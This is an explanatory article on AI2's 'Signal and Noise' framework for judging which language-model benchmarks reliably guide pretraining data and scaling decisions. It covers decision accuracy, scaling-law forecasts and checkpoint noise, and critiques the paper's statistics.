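# Signal and Noise: AI2's framework for reliable language model benchmark decisions

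## How small training runs guide decisions about large models

The signal-to-noise framework is a method for judging which benchmarks developers can rely on when they choose between ways of training a language model. A benchmark is a standard test with automatic scoring, such as a set of exam questions or programming problems. David Heineman, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues propose that a benchmark helps with these choices when its scores differ widely between models (signal) compared with how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of its training (noise). They introduced the framework in *Signal and Noise*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025 and presented that December as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Heineman works at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory that releases its Olmo models with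 their training data and code. The other authors are Ian Magnusson, Yuling Gu, Noah A. Smith, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Kyle Lo and Jesse Dodge.

Most of these choices concern pretraining. In this stage, developers train the model on a very large body of text, the training corpus, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) reasonably well from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. During the run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and run benchmarks on them to track progress.

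When teams assemble training data for a language model, they decide how strictly to filter web pages, whether to remove duplicates, and whether to include code, and each choice changes the model. They can't test every option at full size, because training 13 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes over 500 times as much computation as training 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Instead, they train small models on the candidate datasets and extrapolate from the results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. AI2 used models of just 30 million parameters to settle the data mixture for Olmo 3, according to Heineman (2026) in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*.

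### Ranking corpora with small models

The simplest procedure is to train one small model per corpus, hold everything else fixed, and pick the corpus whose model scores highest. Checking whether this works is expensive, because somebody has to train the large models too, including those on the losing corpora. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, an earlier AI2 project, did exactly that. They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that small models put in the same order as large models do:

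$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[(s_i - s_j)(t_i - t_j) > 0\right]$$

The sum runs over all $M$ pairs of corpora $i$ and $j$. For corpus $i$, $s_i$ is the small model's score (or a forecast based on small models) and $t_i$ is the large model's score. The product of the two differences is positive when the small and large models rank the two corpora in the same order. The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

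Suppose small models score 42, 40 and 39 on corpora A, B and C, and large models score 61, 58 and 59.

| Pair | Better at small size | Better at large size | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |

Two of the three pairs agree, so decision accuracy is about 67%. The measure counts every flipped pair equally, no matter how large the resulting loss. In this example, a team that wanted only the best corpus would have correctly picked A, while a team choosing between B and C would have lost one point by picking the worse one.

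Decision accuracy is a rescaled version of an older statistic, Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. If there are no ties and a share $d$ of pairs is in the right order, then $1 - d$ is in the wrong order, and

$$\tau = d - (1 - d) = 2d - 1.$$

For the three corpora above, tau is 1/3. Random guessing would order half the pairs correctly on average, which gives a tau of zero, so decision accuracy is useful only above 50%. An accuracy of 80% would still leave 60 of the 300 pairs among 25 corpora in the wrong order.

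### Forecasting a score with a scaling law

Developers estimate the score a large model will reach by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of several small models and extending it to the larger size. A ranking at one size does not provide this estimate. *Signal and Noise* uses the two-step scaling law from another AI2 project, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The first step predicts a loss from the size of the run, and the second predicts a benchmark score from that loss.

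The intermediate task loss uses only the correct answers. For example, one question in HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, describes a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and offers four continuations. The task loss is the negative log probability the model assigns to the correct continuation, in bits, divided by the continuation's length in bytes. It is therefore measured in bits-per-byte (BPB), and lower is better. If a model gives a 40-byte answer a probability of one in $2^{40}$, its loss on that answer is 1 bit per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the loss depend less on the model's tokenizer.

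The first formula forecasts this loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ set how quickly loss falls as the model grows, and $B$ and $\beta$ set how quickly it falls as the number of tokens grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. Developers fit all five constants to the small models.

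A second formula, with four more constants, turns loss into accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. If $a$ is positive, the fitted $k$ is negative, so accuracy falls as loss rises. Then $b$ is the floor, $a$ is the height from floor to ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $k$ sets the steepness. The curve has a floor because a weak model, with high loss, scores near chance, which is about 25% on a four-option test. It has a ceiling because even a strong model, with low loss, cannot score above 100%. Accuracy climbs between the two as loss falls.

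Bhagia and colleagues fitted the first formula only to finished models, averaging the loss over the last five checkpoints of each run. They fitted the second to about 1,400 points from both finished and unfinished models, since points from different small models tended to fall on the same curve. Predicting loss first and then accuracy gave an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with more than 30 when they predicted accuracy directly from $N$ and $D$.

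The usual yardstick for such a forecast is the prediction error:

$$\text{prediction error} = \frac{|\text{forecast} - \text{measured score}|}{\text{measured score}}$$

If a model is forecast to score 57 and scores 60, the prediction error is 5%. The error is measured relative to the actual score, so the same three-point miss would count as 30% on a hard test where the model scores 10. A large prediction error on a mathematics or programming test may therefore be due to a low score, even if the forecast missed by only a few points.

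Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, combining four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training text. The smallest amount was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently (called "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model that popularized it), and the largest was ten times that. They used the ladder to forecast the performance of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens (7B-4T) and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion (13B-5T). Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the computation used for the two larger models.

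On four benchmarks, the forecasts came within two points for both targets. One was MMLU, a collection of exam questions across many subjects, where the error was 1.3% for the 7B model and 0.7% for the 13B model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the error was about 17% for both. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between late checkpoints also tended to be the hardest to forecast. *Signal and Noise* later followed up on this observation and extended the ladder to 25 models, adding a 3.2-billion-parameter size and a shorter training run at every size.

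### What DataDecide found

All the ladder models and both targets share one data mixture, so the ladder can show how far a forecast misses, but not whether the miss is small enough for a team to choose the right corpus. To find that out, Magnusson and colleagues needed large models trained on many different corpora. They used 25 corpora, made up of public collections such as Dolma, C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and variants of these with stricter filters, with code or Reddit posts removed, or with two collections blended in different proportions. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 tokens per parameter.

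They also repeated every configuration with three random seeds, which change the initial parameters and the order of the text. In total, they trained 1,050 models, which took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. They stopped most of the repeat runs early to save computation, but at 1 billion parameters they finished all three and used the average to judge which corpus was actually better. The repeats were needed because, for some corpora, scores at that size varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

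Ranking the corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks put about 80% of pairs in the right order. Such a model takes about 2% as much computation to train as the 1-billion-parameter target, by the usual estimate of six times parameters times tokens. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, rose by roughly the same amount each time computation was multiplied by a given factor.

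That average covers very different benchmarks, though. ARC Easy, the simpler set of science questions, gave consistent rankings of corpora from runs that used 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. MMLU also needed little compute. HellaSwag needed far larger models. Its decision accuracy stayed flat over a range of small compute budgets and began to climb only past a threshold. SocialIQA and WinoGrande followed the same pattern. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, decision accuracy rose above a trivial level only when the "small" models were unfinished checkpoints of the target runs themselves. The same small models could therefore give a team a dependable answer or almost no information, depending on the benchmark.

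Magnusson and colleagues then tested whether using scaling laws would lead to better choices than ranking at a single size. They tried eight variants of the method above. Since every run in their collection had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the default variant replaced $N$ and $D$ with a single quantity, total computation. The best of the eight only matched ranking at a single size for the same compute budget.

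This is a little surprising, because ranking corpora at a small size can't reveal that corpus C will later overtake corpus B, as in the worked example, while two fitted scaling curves could in principle cross. The fitted trends in DataDecide did cross often. But ranking still got most pairs right, which suggests that real reversals were fairly rare, and Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell them from random variation in the scores. The size of their errors probably also put scaling laws at a disadvantage. The default scaling law was off by 3.1 points on average, and many of the 25 corpora are closely related. An error of that size can easily swap two similar corpora unless the law errs in the same direction for both.

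The result does not show that scaling laws fail in general. The eight variants were baselines, and the authors released their models partly so that others could try to beat those baselines. The large models had only 1 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show how many pairs would change order again between 1 billion and 30 billion. How the small models are trained also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that much lower learning rates (smaller adjustments at each training step) brought small-run rankings considerably closer to large-run ones.

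### The models and benchmarks in the paper

*Signal and Noise* aims to explain why some benchmarks support good decisions and forecasts while others don't, and most of its evidence comes from these two projects. It uses 225 DataDecide models (25 corpora at nine of the sizes), the 25 ladder models and the ladder's two targets. It adds 20 new 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in random initialization or in the order of the text. It also includes 73 base models from other developers, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the last 30 checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

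These add up to 465, the figure in the body of the paper and in the NeurIPS abstract, while the arXiv abstract gives 375. Both figures overstate the number of distinct models, since 120 of them are successive checkpoints of four training runs. The two abstracts also differ on the number of benchmark results (900,000 on arXiv, 50,000 at NeurIPS), though both give 200 million as the number of individual test items behind them. The evaluation data are public as AI2's *signal-and-noise* dataset, an 85-megabyte download under a permissive licence, so readers can check the counts.

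The 30 benchmarks fall into three groups. The largest tests knowledge and everyday reasoning, and includes MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, BoolQ and the trivia collections TriviaQA and Jeopardy. The mathematics group includes GSM8K (school word problems) and Minerva MATH (competition problems). The programming group includes HumanEval and MBPP, where the score is the share of programs that pass their tests. For one synthetic benchmark, a language model wrote about 30,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles, using a method called AutoBencher.

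Developers use benchmarks such as ARC Easy while building base models. They choose ARC Easy because a model with 150 million parameters can already do better than chance on it, but that doesn't make it a good test for comparing today's strongest systems. A high signal-to-noise ratio on such a test means that it helps developers choose between training runs of a certain size, not that it shows which finished assistant is better.

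## What counts as signal, what counts as noise, and their ratio

Developers calculate a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio from two sets of scores. One set comes from different models trained with about the same amount of computation, and the other comes from the last few checkpoints of a single training run.

Signal is the gap between the best and worst of the different models, relative to their average. If their final scores are $m_1, \dots, m_K$, with mean $\bar{m}$, then

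$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_j m_j - \min_j m_j}{\bar{m}}$$

Noise is the amount by which one model's score moves around near the end of training. If its last $n$ checkpoints score $c_1, \dots, c_n$, with mean $\bar{c}$, then

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{c}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar{c})^2}$$

This is the standard deviation divided by the mean. (The main text of *Signal and Noise* has the mean under the square root, which looks like a misprint, since the authors call the quantity a relative standard deviation.) The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then

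$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}$$

Dividing by the mean puts accuracy and bits-per-byte, which have different units, on a comparable scale. When the two means are close, they nearly cancel in the ratio, so an SNR of 10 means that the gap between the best and worst model is roughly ten times the typical fluctuation of a single model.

CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU have almost the same signal among the DataDecide models, but very different noise:

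| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.056 | 0.01 | about 5.6 |
| MMLU | 0.054 | 0.004 | about 13.5 |

Suppose the average score on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU were 40%. The best and worst models would then be just over 2 points apart on either test, while a single model's score would typically fluctuate by 0.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.16 on MMLU. A half-point gap between two corpora would be about three times the noise on MMLU but barely larger than the noise on CommonsenseQA. These ratios are approximate because the published noise figures are rounded.

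### Why late checkpoints stand in for training noise

Training the same model several times with different random seeds is the most direct way to measure how much of a score is luck, but few teams can afford this for a large model. Using late checkpoints costs much less, because developers save them anyway and only have to run the benchmark.

To test whether this shortcut works, AI2 used its 20 new 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different text order. Training them on 100 billion tokens each took about 23,000 GPU hours. For each group, the researchers averaged every run's score over its last 20 checkpoints, to smooth out short-term fluctuation, and then took the standard deviation across the ten runs. They also measured how much scores jumped around over a whole run, where $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_T$ are the scores from the start of training to the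 end:

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{\big(|u_1-u_0| + |u_2-u_1| + \dots + |u_T-u_{T-1}|\big) - (u_T-u_0)}{T}$$

The first term adds up the sizes of all the changes, up or down, and the second subtracts the net improvement. If a score climbs from 30 to 40 without falling, the two terms cancel and the total variation is zero. If it loses 2 points along the way and regains them, the changes add up to 14 points, the net gain is still 10, and the result is $4/T$.

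Across benchmarks, noise in the last checkpoints correlated strongly with all three alternative measures of noise. The $R^2$ (1 for a perfect linear relationship) was 0.82 for initialization, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for variation over the whole run. The last figure is the least surprising, since the final checkpoints are part of the run.

These correlations mean that late checkpoints can show which benchmarks are noisier, but they don't show that late-checkpoint noise is as large as seed noise. If seed noise were twice as large on every benchmark, $R^2$ would still be 1. So a developer can use late-checkpoint noise to choose between benchmarks, but not as an error bar on the gap between two separately trained models, because that gap also depends on random differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, repeated the same training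 recipe with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. AI2's experiment also covers only one model size, so the relationship could be weaker for larger models.

Real progress can also inflate the noise. If a model is still improving steadily at the end of training and its last five checkpoints score 50, 50.25, 50.5, 50.75 and 51, the formula gives a noise of 0.008, twice the figure for MMLU above, even though none of the variation is random. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying a model's internal workings. When a measure improves during training, some of its variance between checkpoints reflects real improvement. Total variation, unlike the standard deviation, subtracts steady improvement.

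### How many checkpoints are enough

To decide how many checkpoints to use, the authors assumed that their scores are independent and normally distributed. In that case, the estimated standard deviation $s$ from $n$ checkpoints is related to the true value $\sigma$ by

$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{n-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. They wanted $s$ to be within one $\sigma$ of the true value with 95% probability, and concluded that this takes nine checkpoints. But the requirement is very loose. Any estimate below twice the true value passes, including one close to zero, and by the same formula two checkpoints are already enough.

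Their empirical check is more informative. They treated the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as the true value, then repeatedly estimated it from subsets of 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints. Estimates from five checkpoints nearly always met the loose requirement, but for most benchmarks they came within 20% of the true value less than half the time. Estimates from 20 checkpoints came within 20% at least 95% of the time for 27 of the 36 benchmarks and averages in the paper's table (the text gives 34 of 39).

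Even this is somewhat optimistic, because each set of 20 came from the same 30 checkpoints used to calculate the true value. Under the paper's assumptions, an estimate from 20 new checkpoints would fall within 20% of the true value a little under 80% of the time. Five checkpoints are therefore enough for a rough estimate, and about 20 for a fairly close one. The paper's main experiments with small models use only five checkpoints per model, but average the noise over all 25 corpora, so each estimate draws on 125 scores.

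The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same run, and a model that happens to do well at one may still do well at the next. Five consecutive checkpoints would then contain less information than five independent ones and tend to understate the noise. The check with subsets can't detect this, because it draws checkpoints from all over the last 30, and most of those aren't next to each other.

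A single bad checkpoint can also distort the estimate. On MMLU, subsets of five met the loose requirement only 83% of the time, while on nearly every other benchmark they always did. One stray score would produce this pattern, since a random five of 30 checkpoints will leave out any particular one 25 times in 30, or 83% of the time. It would also help explain why MMLU's noise is 0.023 for the 7B model but only 0.010 for the 1B model and 0.006 for the 13B one. Plotting the scores before calculating their standard deviation would reveal such an outlier.

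### Why signal is the range

"Signal and Noise" compares more than 20 measures of how spread out the models' scores are, including the variance, the average distance between pairs of models, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) and the Gini coefficient (best known for measuring income inequality). It uses the one whose ratio to noise best matched decision accuracy. The standard deviation divided by the mean did almost as well.

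Signal and Noise measures signal with "relative dispersion", which is meant to reward scores that are both widely and evenly spread. But the formula is the range divided by the mean, and the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Five models scoring 30, 31, 32, 33 and 40 have the same range as five scoring 30, 32.5, 35, 37.5 and 40. In the first group, most of the signal comes from one unusually good model, and the benchmark may be of little help in choosing between the other four.

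The range also tends to grow as more models are included. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.9 standard deviations among 25 models but only 2.8 among eight. With 25 models, the baseline for a useless benchmark is therefore an SNR of about 3.9, the value expected if the corpora were equally good and the models' final scores differed only by random amounts as large as the noise. CommonsenseQA's 5.6 is only modestly above that baseline, while MMLU's 13.5 is well above it. Some published ratios are below it, which can happen if the run used to measure noise fluctuates more than the models being compared, or is still improving.

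The choice of models matters as well as their number. AI2 had no large models trained on 25 different corpora, so for larger sizes it measured signal among at least eight base models, mostly from other developers, whose training computation was within 10% of the matching OLMo 2 model's. The noise came from OLMo 2's own last 30 checkpoints. The SNR changes a great deal from one group to another:

| Benchmark | 1B, 25 corpora | 1B, mixed developers | 7B | 13B | 32B |
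|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

From the second "1B" column onward, the column headings give the size of the OLMo 2 model. HellaSwag loses its advantage because strong models all score similarly. From that column to the last, its signal falls from 0.180 to 0.028, while its noise only falls from 0.005 to 0.003. Minerva MATH improves because its noise drops much faster, from 0.250 to 0.040, than its signal, which falls from 0.568 to 0.409. Models from different developers differ in much more than their training corpora, so a high SNR among them doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can separate two similar corpora. It therefore makes little sense to quote a benchmark's SNR without naming the models used to calculate it.

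### Questions, answers and training runs

Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so late-checkpoint noise leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends treating a benchmark as a sample from a larger "question universe". If a model gets a share $p$ of $N$ unrelated questions right, the standard error of its score is

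$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The error can be much larger when questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage. Anthropic found that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of what a training curve can miss. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model would repeat its own answers on every run, the second is not reliably better, because each score could easily change by five with another 100 questions of the same kind.

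A model that writes out its answers adds another source of variation, because it can answer the same question differently on each attempt. If $A$ is a model's score on question $x$, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}_x\big(\text{E}[A \mid x]\big) + \text{E}_x\big(\text{Var}[A \mid x]\big)$$

The first part, which Wang calls data noise, comes from some questions being harder than others. The second, prediction noise, comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Developers can reduce prediction noise by averaging over several attempts, but they can reduce the uncertainty from data noise only by adding questions.

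Comparing two models question by question also helps, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models that each solve about half would normally need to be about 12 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated attempts cuts this to between 2 and 4 points.

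After this kind of pairing, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. It was about twice as large on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and about six times as large when two training runs from the same checkpoint were tested on repairing real software. In such cases a training curve is a reasonable guide to the noise, even though it ignores the choice of questions. This partly supports AI2's approach, which mostly compares closely related models. But Wang's examples involve written answers, while many of AI2's benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where developers can compare the probabilities of the options without sampling an answer.

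Scores can also vary with the random seed used for training. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models that differed only in their seed and saved each one every 10 billion tokens, up to 210 billion. At each of these 21 points they took the standard deviation of the ten scores, then averaged the 21 values. This measures seed noise directly but requires ten full training runs.

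A benchmark can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. BoolQ has low question-sampling error, but its scores vary a lot between checkpoints. This may be because every answer is yes or no, so a slight shift in a model's preference for "yes" could change many answers at once. Resampling the questions at a single checkpoint would not reveal this shift, because the preference there is the same for every question.

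### Other ratios with the same name

Several other projects also report a "signal-to-noise ratio", usually with a different numerator. One is *Eval-Arena* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compares thousands of pairs of models. Two others are *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026), which looked for Portuguese benchmarks that are useful during training, and *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), which did the same for Finnish.

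| Source | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| *Signal and Noise* | Gap between the best and worst model | Variation between late checkpoints |
| Madaan and colleagues | Score of a single model | Variation between ten seeds |
| *Eval-Arena* | Gain from doubling model size | Statistical uncertainty in comparing two models |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Mean score over a run's checkpoints | Variation between those checkpoints |
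| Kytöniemi and colleagues | Median late score minus the chance score | Variation between the last five checkpoints |

*Eval-Arena* is closest to AI2's approach in that its signal is a difference between models. But doubling a model's size may change its score far more than filtering its training data slightly differently.

A mean score divided by a standard deviation is the inverse of relative noise. It doesn't compare models, and it can be high for a benchmark on which a model isn't improving. Corrêa and colleagues calculated it for nine existing Portuguese benchmarks, using checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. FAQUAD NLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, had the highest ratio, at 12.2. Yet the rank correlation between its score and the amount of training was only 0.03, so the model made hardly any consistent progress on it. ENEM, a set of Brazilian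 exam questions, had a ratio of 4.5 but a correlation of 0.88. This happens partly because steady improvement over a long run raises the standard deviation and so lowers the ratio. The researchers also looked at the correlation, so they kept ENEM and left out FAQUAD NLI.

Kytöniemi and colleagues partly solve this problem by subtracting the score a model would get by guessing. Their rule amounts to

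$$\frac{\text{median score} - \text{chance score}}{\text{standard deviation}} > 3$$

For example, if a model scores 26% on a four-option test with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, subtracting the 25% expected from guessing lowers the ratio from 52 to 2, and the test fails. The rule doesn't show whether a benchmark can distinguish between models, so the researchers separately required the ranking of their models to stay fairly stable from one checkpoint to the next.

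Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that scores near chance can also vary little for purely arithmetical reasons. If a model gets a question right with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its result is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, 0.43 when it is 25% and 0.3 when it is 10%. They measured how much results on individual questions varied between eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model. The typical standard deviation was 0.26 on HellaSwag, where the model got about half the questions right, and 0.07 on MMLU, where it was near chance. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ shrank the gap between the two benchmarks only from 3.7-fold to 3.1-fold, so arithmetic explains a small part of it. They attribute most of the rest to HellaSwag's wrong answers, which its designers chose to seem plausible to weak models. The model often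 favors the right answer by so little that a different seed can change its choice.

AI2's noise behaves differently at low scores, because dividing by a small mean makes fluctuations look larger. But it can't detect a model that always picks option A. Such a model would score about 25% at every checkpoint, so its noise would be zero and its mean score divided by its standard deviation would be infinite. AI2's signal offers some protection, because if all the models answered this way, the gap between the best and worst would also be zero.

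## How well the ratio predicts which small-scale results hold up

Random fluctuation can put two models in the wrong order, and how often it does so depends on how large the gap between them is compared with the noise. Suppose that two models' true scores differ by $d$, and that each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The measured difference then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, so

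$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the true gap equals the noise, the better model comes out ahead 76% of the time. If the gap is three times the noise, it does so 98% of the time.

A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can still misorder models with similar scores. With an SNR of 10, the best and worst of 25 models differ by $10s$. If the models are evenly spaced, that range is divided into 24 gaps of only $0.42s$, and the benchmark will order neighbours correctly about 62% of the time. Across all 300 pairs, it would be right about 92% of the time, because most pairs aren't neighbours. Such a benchmark is therefore useful for discarding bad corpora but unreliable for choosing between the best two.

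Decision accuracy also depends on the large models' scores, which have noise of their own. If the small models come out in the right order with probability $p$ and the large ones with probability $q$, the two results agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If the true gap between two corpora is three times the noise at both sizes, the small and large models have about a 97% chance of ranking them the same way. This assumes that the same corpus is truly better at both sizes. If the true order reverses, the chance of agreement is only 3%, and a less noisy benchmark makes the wrong choice more consistent. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) comes from models of one size, so it can't reveal a reversal. How well it predicts decision accuracy in practice depends on how rare reversals are.

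### The test on decision accuracy

*Signal and Noise* tests the prediction on the DataDecide models, using those with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how the 25 corpora rank at 1 billion. The signal comes from the small models' final scores, and the noise from their last five checkpoints. Across the benchmarks in OLMES, AI2's standard evaluation suite, SNR and decision accuracy correlated at $R = 0.791$. A linear fit on SNR explains about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy ($R^2 = 0.626$).

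Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, as one would expect if accuracy depends on $d/s$. Magnusson and colleagues had already seen that either low noise or high signal can make a benchmark reliable. Among their 150-million-parameter models, MMLU ranked corpora reliably because its scores varied little between random seeds, while ARC Easy did so because its scores differed widely between corpora.

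The figure of 0.626 is probably a little high. An appendix table gives an $R^2$ of 0.569 for the same definition of signal. The authors also chose that definition because it fitted these data best, and they didn't test it on a new set of models. The choice doesn't seem to have mattered much, though, since the $R^2$ was 0.566 for the standard deviation divided by the mean and 0.546 for the average gap between pairs divided by the mean. Not dividing by the mean made more difference, lowering the $R^2$ for the range from 0.569 to 0.457.

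The relationship looks weaker across all 30 benchmarks. For each one, the paper lists the SNR among 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models. On the benchmarks' usual scores, the correlation between the two is about 0.56, or 0.71 using the logarithm of the SNR. This isn't quite the same test, because the SNR comes from the larger models.

Two of the exceptions are tests where the model writes a short answer. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, has an SNR of 23.8 but a decision accuracy of 59.7%. TriviaQA has an SNR of 27.9 and a decision accuracy of 68.3%. If noise were the only problem, and 25 evenly spaced models had SQuAD's SNR at both sizes, the small and large models would rank about 96% of pairs the same way. Either the smaller models' scores are much noisier or much more tightly bunched than the larger ones', or the ranking of the corpora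 changes as the models grow. The published figures don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that a high SNR at 1 billion parameters doesn't guarantee reliable decisions from experiments at 150 million.

AI2 also checked how much decision accuracy depends on which checkpoint a team evaluates. The researchers randomly picked one of the last five checkpoints of the 300-million-parameter models and one of the last five at 1 billion, recalculated decision accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. On benchmarks with a higher SNR, decision accuracy was higher on average and varied less. MMLU and CommonsenseQA have nearly the same signal, but MMLU is less noisy and, as expected, its results were more stable.

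The greater stability is partly automatic, because swapping one of a model's last five scores for another can't change the ranking much if those scores are close together. The higher average is better evidence for the framework, because stable scores could just as easily have produced a stable but wrong ranking.

### The test on scaling-law forecasts

To test whether noise predicts the size of scaling-law forecast errors, AI2 fitted its two-step law to the final checkpoints of the small ladder models and forecast the scores of OLMo 2 13B. The researchers measured noise over that model's last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 training steps apart. Across 30 benchmarks, the correlation between noise and prediction error was $R = 0.653$ ($R^2 = 0.426$). The test doesn't use signal because there is only one target model.

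The authors conjecture that noise in the target's score sets a floor under the error. Even a perfect forecast of the model's average score will usually miss the score at one particular checkpoint. If the noise is normally distributed, the average size of the miss is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8s.$$

This floor applies to the average error over many forecasts, not to each forecast. A perfect forecast would land within one standard deviation of the measured score 68% of the time, and sometimes almost exactly on it, so a single very small error may be partly luck.

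| Benchmark | Noise at 13B | Average miss of a perfect forecast | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| TriviaQA | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| MMLU | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K | 3.7% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| DROP | 1.9% | 1.5% | 68.8% |

All figures are relative to the model's measured score. SocialIQA's error is smaller than its noise, so the same forecast could easily have looked two or three times worse on another checkpoint. TriviaQA's error is more than ten times its noise, so the law really does miss by about 3%. "Signal and Noise" recommends basing decisions on benchmarks where both error and noise are low. When two benchmarks have similar errors, it treats the error on the less noisy one as more reliable, because that error depends more on the fit and less on chance.

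Noise can't account for the largest errors. The forecasts missed by more than 30 points on DROP, whose questions about a passage often require counting or arithmetic, and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The relative error was about 67% for BBH and either 59% or 69% for DROP, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. DROP's noise was only 1.9%, so measuring the 13B model's score more precisely would hardly have helped.

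The loss forecasts for these two benchmarks were much closer, with errors of 11% and 13%, so the problem seems to be mainly in converting loss into a score. The fitted S-curve may have the wrong shape, or it may be so steep that a modest error in the loss becomes a large error in the score.

The correlation of 0.653 arises partly because noise and prediction error are both divided by the model's score, so both tend to be large when the score is low. In a rough check of 29 of the benchmarks using the paper's tables, the correlation is about 0.77 when noise and error are both relative to the score, but only about 0.3 when both are in percentage points. The 0.77 differs from the published 0.653, and the tables don't always match the text. For example, the text gives the error on MBPP+, a programming test, as around 2–3%, while the tables give 33% and 39.5%. Noisier benchmarks seem somewhat harder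 to forecast, but the published correlation probably overstates how much of the difficulty is due to noise.

Bhagia and colleagues had earlier reported a result that looked stronger. They measured the noise in a small model's loss over its last ten checkpoints, which a team can do before training the large model. Across ten benchmarks, this noise had a correlation of 0.821 with the error in predicting the 7B model's accuracy from its actual loss, and 0.855 for the 13B model.

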